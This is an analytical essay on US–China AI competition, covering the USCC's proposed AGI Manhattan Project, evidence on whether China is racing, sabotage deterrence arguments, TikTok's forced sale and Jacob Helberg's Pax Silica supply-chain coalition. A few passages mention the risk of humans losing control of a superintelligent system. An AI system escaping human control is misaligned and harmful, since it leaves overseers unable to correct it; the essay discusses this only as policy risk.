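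Planning for AGI now looks sensible, whatever the commission knew when it proposed it, because later events have supported the premise better than the report did. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the USCC, notes that by the end of 2025 systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek had all reached gold-medal level on International Math Olympiad questions. Luong thinks that making models bigger brings diminishing returns, but also describes gains from better architectures and from training models to reason in steps. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* placed recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes better AI, at the center of the debate over American technology controls.

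Its definition would still cause trouble. Being "as good as" humans in every domain is a much lower bar than surpassing the best human at every task, and the commission's sentence demands both. A program manager would not know which one counts as success. (The commission's own website, in USCC's *Recommendations*, has AGI "usurp" the sharpest human minds, which is presumably a slip.)

### Would the first country keep its lead?

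The original Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949 with help from spies inside the American program.

AI may be even harder to keep from rivals. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that China's top models trailed American ones by several months or more (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). He said that part of the catching up comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have documented distillation campaigns. So a company that sells access to its best model also helps its rivals, although Chan thinks that distillation has limits and that Chinese labs have made real innovations too.

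Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think that AGI would be different. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could widen instead of closing. The leader would need enough chips to keep going, and the United States is well ahead in chips. xAI trained Grok 4 with about 33 times as much computation as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's largest model of 2025, according to figures in Luong's paper. A runaway lead is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that one would last.

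*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that racing to build superintelligence is more dangerous if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability, which the second half of the commission's definition comes close to describing. A rival that sees itself losing would have a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes. A system powerful enough to defeat China would also be powerful enough to do great harm if its makers lost control of it, or to let whoever runs it escape democratic checks at home.

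Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The remedy for a trust dilemma is an agreement that both sides can verify.

This reply is strong against anyone who holds that AGI is both decisive and dangerous. It is weaker against someone who thinks AGI would be very useful but not decisive, or that the control problem is manageable. It also depends on verification, and while inspectors can count large data centers, they would have a much harder time detecting a better algorithm.

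### Is China racing to build AGI?

Helberg's statement to Reuters was unqualified, and he gave no evidence for it. Lovely looked for evidence in the report and found none. China's 2017 AI plan does set a goal of world leadership by 2030, but the passages Lovely quotes are about building an industry worth 1 trillion yuan and writing AI regulations. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, though it was later found to have only four. Lovely complained that after a year of hearings, the commission should have been able to show that China was racing to build AGI, though he did not rule out that it was.

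Kuiken's reasoning suggests why the report contains so little evidence. He told the other commissioners that they should assume "at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to find out. The commission reasoned the same way about quantum computing in its 2025 report, where it presumed that China is racing and is probably hiding its most advanced work. But if a lack of evidence is compatible with a secret race, no finding could count against one. Preparing for surprises is still prudent, and DeepSeek surprised many people in January 2025 with a model close to the American frontier.

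The evidence from 2026 mostly goes against Helberg. Chan testified that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". They want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and are especially interested in robots. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI. But Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent around $80 billion in 2025.

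Luong reached much the same view from inside the USCC, sixteen months after the commission had called for a race. Luong's paper describes a Chinese theory that AI leadership will go to the country that uses AI everywhere and improves it through use, rather than the one that builds a single breakthrough model. Chinese labs publish their models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and charge little for access. Factories and developers adopt the models, and using them generates data for building better ones.

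Some of the confusion may come from translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is often translated as "artificial general intelligence", but Luong notes that in Chinese documents it means broadly capable AI and does not imply equality with human minds. An American who reads that Beijing supports "AGI" could easily think Beijing has the same goal as the commission's recommendation.

The question remains open for three reasons. First, Luong doesn't know whether Beijing prefers this strategy or has settled for it because American export controls limit its supply of chips. If chips are the constraint, China might join a race once it has more computing power. Second, Helberg could reply that the state's intentions matter less than they seem to, because under civil-military fusion Beijing could take over whatever DeepSeek or Alibaba builds. Third, China plainly wants AI for its armed forces. Stan (2026)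 writes in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* that the USCC's latest report finds China evading export controls to get the chips its military AI depends on.

China is competing hard in AI, and a few of its companies say they want AGI, but there is no good public evidence of a state race to build it. China does have a state program that resembles a Manhattan Project, but it is for semiconductors. Chan makes that comparison about China's effort to produce its own advanced chips and says that American controls in Trump's first term and under Joe Biden "kicked" it "into high gear". So on chips, at least, Beijing reacted to Washington, which bears on the dispute over whether it would behave the same way regardless of American policy.

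### Would a state program be faster and safe enough?

AGI development does not obviously lack money. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's dollars. Chan reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, about twenty times as much.

The government could help more with things that companies can't simply buy. Helberg told Tong that energy infrastructure was a significant bottleneck and suggested faster permits for data centers. A DX rating could give AI companies priority for scarce electrical equipment, though other buyers would wait longer. A state program might also protect its models better against theft. These are decent arguments for particular measures, most of which don't require a race to AGI.

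The commission paid much less attention to risk. Its full list of recommendations includes an investigation of safety certificates for consumer products and medical devices imported from China, but no safety testing of the AGI that Congress would fund and nothing about how to control it.

When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control, he answered that he would rather the US government had the capability, adding, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He conceded that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront. His answer is a good argument about who should own a system that obeys its owner, but it doesn't address the danger of a system humans can't control, which would be no safer if a democracy built it. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios that complacency while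 China surged ahead would concern him more than light regulation.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raise a different problem in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Schmidt used to run Google and Wang ran the data company Scale AI, so the objection doesn't come from opponents of the industry. They point out that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assumes rivals won't interfere. China could see the data centers and would have strong reason to sabotage them, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. They expect this threat to hold all sides back and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

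"Superintelligence Strategy" still recommends that the United States compete, by making more chips at home and keeping advanced ones away from adversaries. The standoff it describes has weaknesses, because it works only if each side can tell how close the other is, and an attack meant to delay a project could start the war it was supposed to prevent. But the commission's recommendation did not discuss sabotage, which any crash program would have to deal with.

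### What became of the proposal

Congress has not created the program. It came closest in the defense bill of December 2025, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of advanced AI, including AGI. By contrast, the government adopted the second recommendation on the commission's 2024 list, which was to end the duty-free treatment of parcels worth less than $800. Trump ended the exemption by executive order in 2025, and Congress repealed it from 2027.

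In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for training AI. The mission's stated purpose is faster scientific discovery rather than AGI, although it involves some of the contractors one would expect in an AGI program. In July 2025, Trump had also ordered faster permitting for data centers, the one concrete measure Helberg had suggested to Reuters.

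Helberg was no longer a member of the commission when it issued the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), and none of the public recommendations among the report's top ten calls for an AGI program. The first would have a single agency enforce export controls and sanctions. Another would have China rent the most advanced American chips through the cloud instead of buying them, and another sets a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. The second recommendation is classified and concerns "advanced technology competition", so it could in principle still include the AGI proposal.

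Kuiken's emphasis changed too. In August 2026, after leading a commission delegation to China, he called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation" in a Reuters interview, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). By November he was vice chair, and the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) had one chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control AI "from Wafer to Weights". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commission wants independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models before anyone uses them in critical infrastructure or with sensitive personal data. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales won't use up manufacturing capacity that America needs.

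These proposals are closer to *The Wires of War* than the proposal for a Manhattan Project was. Two days after the commission's report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published an investigation that compares Chinese AI models to Huawei's equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. By the time Washington acted, removing the equipment cost billions of dollars. The committee fears that American companies are starting to depend on Chinese models in the same way.

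## What Helberg pursued in Washington: TikTok and Pax Silica

TikTok was the first big test of the book's rule against Chinese Communist Party control of digital infrastructure "in whole or in part." The video app belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, and about 170 million Americans used it.

### TikTok

The case for suspending TikTok rests on two worries from the book. ByteDance held a lot of data about its users, and Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services. ByteDance's algorithm also determined which video each person saw next, so a small change to it could make a topic more or less visible without anyone noticing. That is the newsfeed censorship Helberg describes, except that a Chinese company would control the feed itself and wouldn't need fake accounts. Both worries are about what Beijing could do, and the US government acknowledged in court that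 it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw.

Helberg campaigned for a TikTok ban while he was a USCC commissioner, including on a podcast episode that Hudson Institute's *How to Ban TikTok and Crush the CCP's Technological Onslaught* describes. He also founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with members of Congress. His influence on the TikTok bill is hard to judge, because the House passed it by 352 votes to 65 in March 2024, and a margin that wide rarely depends on one advocate.

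The law, which Joe Biden signed that April, gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok's American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept carrying the app would face large fines. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, mainly because of concerns about user data, and TikTok went offline for less than a day. Trump then took office and repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration arranged a sale.

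The sale closed in January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi state-backed investor MGX each took 15 percent of a new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit. It also licenses its algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American users' data.

Helberg got most of what he wanted, but the result falls short of the standard in his book. ByteDance is still an owner "in part", and Congress had written the law to rule out cooperation with ByteDance over the algorithm. One of the new owners also answers to an autocratic government, though a friendly one.

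### What Pax Silica is

Helberg became Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs in October 2025. On December 12 he launched Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed first, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology think tank. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January.

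The biggest expansion came at a summit in June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) lists the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece as new members, with Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama due to sign the same week. By August the coalition had 25 signatories. The separate AI Opportunity Statement had 35, but it commits its signatories to little beyond a shared outlook on AI.

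Members sign the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a non-binding text of about two pages. They agree to reduce "excessive dependencies", to coordinate against dumping (selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices) and to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". They also seek to build trusted networks, including fiber-optic cables and data centers. In return, they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology. The declaration sets no quotas, deadlines or penalties.

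The argument for such a coalition is fairly strong. China has near-monopolies over some critical minerals and used them to retaliate in the tariff war that Trump began in 2025. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) justifies joining by arguing that secure chip supply chains matter more as AI reshapes economies. No member has the minerals, refineries, factories and customers to replace China alone, but a group of them might.

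### From minerals to models

Helberg explained the plan, which begins with mines, at a January event transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). If a company opens a refinery outside China for a metal that chipmakers need, Chinese producers can flood the market until the price falls below the refinery's costs. When the refinery closes, its customers have to buy from China again. Helberg wants members to agree on measures against dumping and to give each other preferential access to minerals. He also mentioned "dependency caps", which would limit reliance on a supplier and tighten over time.

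Helberg estimated that Pax Silica's nine members at the time had about 76 percent of the world's chip manufacturing capacity. Taiwan, which makes most cutting-edge chips, was taking part but had not signed. He pointed out that chip companies often don't know where their suppliers' minerals come from, because they send a design to a manufacturer and get a finished product back. He proposes using software to track goods and predict shortages, much as Amazon predicts what its customers will order.

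Finally, the chips go into data centers that run American AI models, and Washington encourages partners to build on those models. Helberg compared this to an app store, where the best store is the one with the most apps. He conceded a trade-off, since every export puts American technology in more hands and makes leaks more likely.

Pax Silica has little public money behind it. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and it later offered up to $50 million for a cargo-tracking system that would start in Panama. Shippers there would use cryptographic records to prove what a container holds, AI would assess the risk, and trusted cargo would clear customs faster. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), from the small news outlet Bureaucracy Times, points out that the announcement does not mean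 the money has been spent. By mid-November the outlet had found no record of how much of the $250 million Congress had provided or who had won the Panama contract.

Even if all $250 million arrives, it is less than Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend every four hours in 2026. Helberg responds that governments shouldn't pay for or run these projects, but should remove obstacles so that private companies will invest. That may work for data centers, which companies are eager to build. Investors will be harder to persuade to fund a refinery that Chinese competitors can bankrupt, so the price problem has to be solved first.

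### The hub in the Philippines

The coalition's flagship project is an industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. Helberg discussed it on a technology podcast in May. Poddtoppen's episode listing, *Pax Silica*, describes 4,000 acres that will become an "economic security zone". The hub is meant to put manufacturing and logistics for the AI supply chain on one site in a friendly country. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. promised "quality jobs" from it in his annual address in July.

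Many Filipinos are unconvinced. More than 70 organizations have formed a network against the project, according to New York Times reporting cited by Maxwell (2026) in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*. The project could use up to 90 million liters of water a day, according to government estimates, and opponents say it could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

The sovereignty objection is about who would be in charge. Podcast Digest's *Pax Silica*, an automated summary of the May episode, says the State Department would take custody of the land under "embassy-grade authorities", with two years to negotiate tax and investor protections. If that is accurate, the worry is reasonable. Local police can't enter an embassy without permission, and an industrial zone has far more workers, accidents and commercial disputes than an embassy.

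In an interview with Seth (2026), published in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*, Helberg addressed the suggestion that Manila's jurisdiction could be eroded. The South China Morning Post presented the interview as giving "a commitment to the Philippines". His assurance has some value, but an interview doesn't bind a later administration. Manila's jurisdiction depends mainly on whether the final agreement leaves Philippine courts, police and tax collectors with authority over the site.

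*The Wires of War* warns countries against letting a foreign power own infrastructure they rely on. The hub is not equivalent to a Huawei network, because the Philippines is a US treaty ally and its elected government chose the project. Still, a Filipino farmer could fairly ask why the warning about foreign control of critical sites should apply only to China.

### Having to choose

In January a journalist asked Helberg whether countries on good terms with China were too "on the fence" to join. He replied, "probably not". He said a "purity test" would leave the United States without friends, and that to compete "you have to meet people where they are".

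By August the State Department was preparing a harder line. China had launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and Kazakhstan had joined both groups. The Reuters report *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) describes a draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In it, officials warned that membership in Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside" membership in groups with conflicting expectations. The department would not comment on the leak, and later that month Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, reported that the letter had not been sent.

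Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who advises companies on political risk, called Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026) but doubted that Washington should force countries to choose sides. He said many governments already worry about depending on the United States, and Trump's policies may not last. The United States also wants Kazakhstan's minerals, and enforcing the ultimatum by expelling Kazakhstan would hand them to China, the country on which Pax Silica is meant to reduce dependence. But a coalition that shares sensitive technology can't ignore what its members share with Beijing. A rule covering chips and models but not minerals would make more sense, and Helberg himself said in January that minerals are "just not that sensitive".

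The United States and nine partners signed the latest agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, on November 15 at a retreat Helberg convened. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to protect sensitive technologies, including manufacturing know-how, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy and communications. Five working groups will cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and resilience.

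That is far fewer than the 25 governments that had signed the original declaration by August. The Philippines, host of the flagship hub, was not among the ten. Nor was any EU country, although Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU governments had objected beforehand to vague definitions, the treatment of the term "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate. The declaration never names China, but Beijing seems to have understood it as aimed at China. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

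### Why Helberg thinks the United States can stay ahead

Helberg bases his case for the United States mainly on its companies. In July he told Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, that China is taking a state-led approach to AI while Washington draws on its "incredible companies". He had made the same case at Hudson, where he called the private sector America's "biggest weapon" and said the country does less well when the government builds things itself.

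This is in tension with the call for a Manhattan Project that he signed in 2024. The commission wanted to use private contractors, so the two positions don't completely contradict each other, but the goal has changed. Helberg now describes three races, for the best technology, for market share and for secure supply chains. He said that "exquisite technology that no one uses" will not win. This is surprisingly close to the Chinese theory Luong described, that the country that uses AI most widely will come out ahead.

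His vocabulary has also changed. He used neither "Gray War" nor "AGI" at Hudson or in his 2026 State Department essay, *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. At Hudson he called chips "the primary theater of strategic competition", the kind of phrase he set out in the book to replace with "war". He also insisted that Pax Silica is "not a China strategy, it's an America strategy". Yet Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI* recounts that he told Politico the aim was to "basically block" China's Belt and Road Initiative, its program of building infrastructure abroad, by denying it ports and highways. His underlying view of China seems much the same, but he is now recruiting the Emirates and Kazakhstan, which both trade heavily with China, so he has good reason to avoid the word "war".

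### Depending on Washington

New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* quotes Helberg as saying that in the AI era "dependency is vulnerability". His partners faced that risk themselves in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for three weeks. Helberg told Seth that the ban was meant to prevent cyberattacks on infrastructure in the United States and allied countries. That is a serious reason, given how good these models are at hacking, but a foreign bank that had built its systems on Fable 5 would still have lost access overnight. Experts cited in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) think erratic decisions like this weaken the American sales pitch, especially when anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and keep it.

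In "The Digital Sovereignty Trap," Helberg argues against countries building their own AI. He imagines forty governments each funding a national champion to copy what the other thirty-nine are doing, in markets too small to support even one. By the time they finish, he argues, American companies will have moved on. The economic argument is persuasive. However, a government might accept an inferior model at a higher price because nobody abroad can switch it off, and the essay doesn't address that motive. Helberg appeals to the same motive in his book when he asks Americans to pay more for equipment that Beijing can't control. He could answer that allies are safer to depend on than adversaries, which is true, but the June ban applied to allies too.

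### How much of the book became policy

The book's economic remedy was to bring manufacturing home. Helberg still wants more factories and chip plants in the United States. The State Department is also working with Stanford on a training program for advanced manufacturing, in line with the book's call to overhaul education. But he told the Hudson audience that America would not match China "factory for factory", and he now expects it to rely heavily on automation and robotics, which he played down in 2021.

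His change of mind about 5G is more striking. The book treats the lack of an American rival to Huawei as a grave weakness, but in "The Digital Sovereignty Trap" Helberg writes that the United States sensibly bought its 5G equipment from trusted allies and concentrated on software and AI. "America did not win the future by manufacturing the antenna," he concludes. This is probably the better position, since Ericsson and Nokia make good equipment. It also means that the United States can rely on allies for the back end, which Helberg considered the more dangerous front in the book.

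The compact of democracies has fared worst. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies, Kazakhstan is authoritarian, and the Pax Silica Declaration doesn't mention democracy. Helberg is open about this. He told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar, by signing the same document, had agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". There is a decent practical case for including these countries, because the Gulf has capital and energy and Kazakhstan has minerals. The United States also worked with many dictators during the Cold War. But in the book, Helberg presents the Gray War as a conflict between democracy and autocracy, and a coalition that includes autocracies can't easily represent democracy's side, though it can still contain China.

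Control of the back end has carried over best. The cables, ports, data centers and networks in the two declarations are the physical layer that Helberg wrote about, and members promise to keep hostile governments from controlling them. The front end, where he began at Google, is almost absent, and none of the five working groups covers disinformation or censorship.

Helberg also still argues, as he did in the book, that Washington and the technology industry should work together. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost everything his team does involves "working in lockstep with our private companies". His past work for Google and Palantir is an issue here because both companies could gain if partner countries adopt American technology. Palantir sells supply-chain software, and Google sells cloud computing and AI models. The Revolving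 Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, profiles him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

Helberg treats closeness to business as the strategy's main advantage. He answered the related charge that Pax Silica only serves American interests by saying that Israel and the Emirates had used American technology to build strong industries of their own, but this doesn't address the worry about particular companies. Federal ethics rules generally keep officials out of contracts and similar matters involving a former employer for a year after they leave it, but they don't stop an official from shaping a broad policy that benefits a whole industry. Helberg's past jobs aren't evidence that he has favored anyone, but they are a good reason for the State Department to publish who wins the Panama contract and how it chose the winner.
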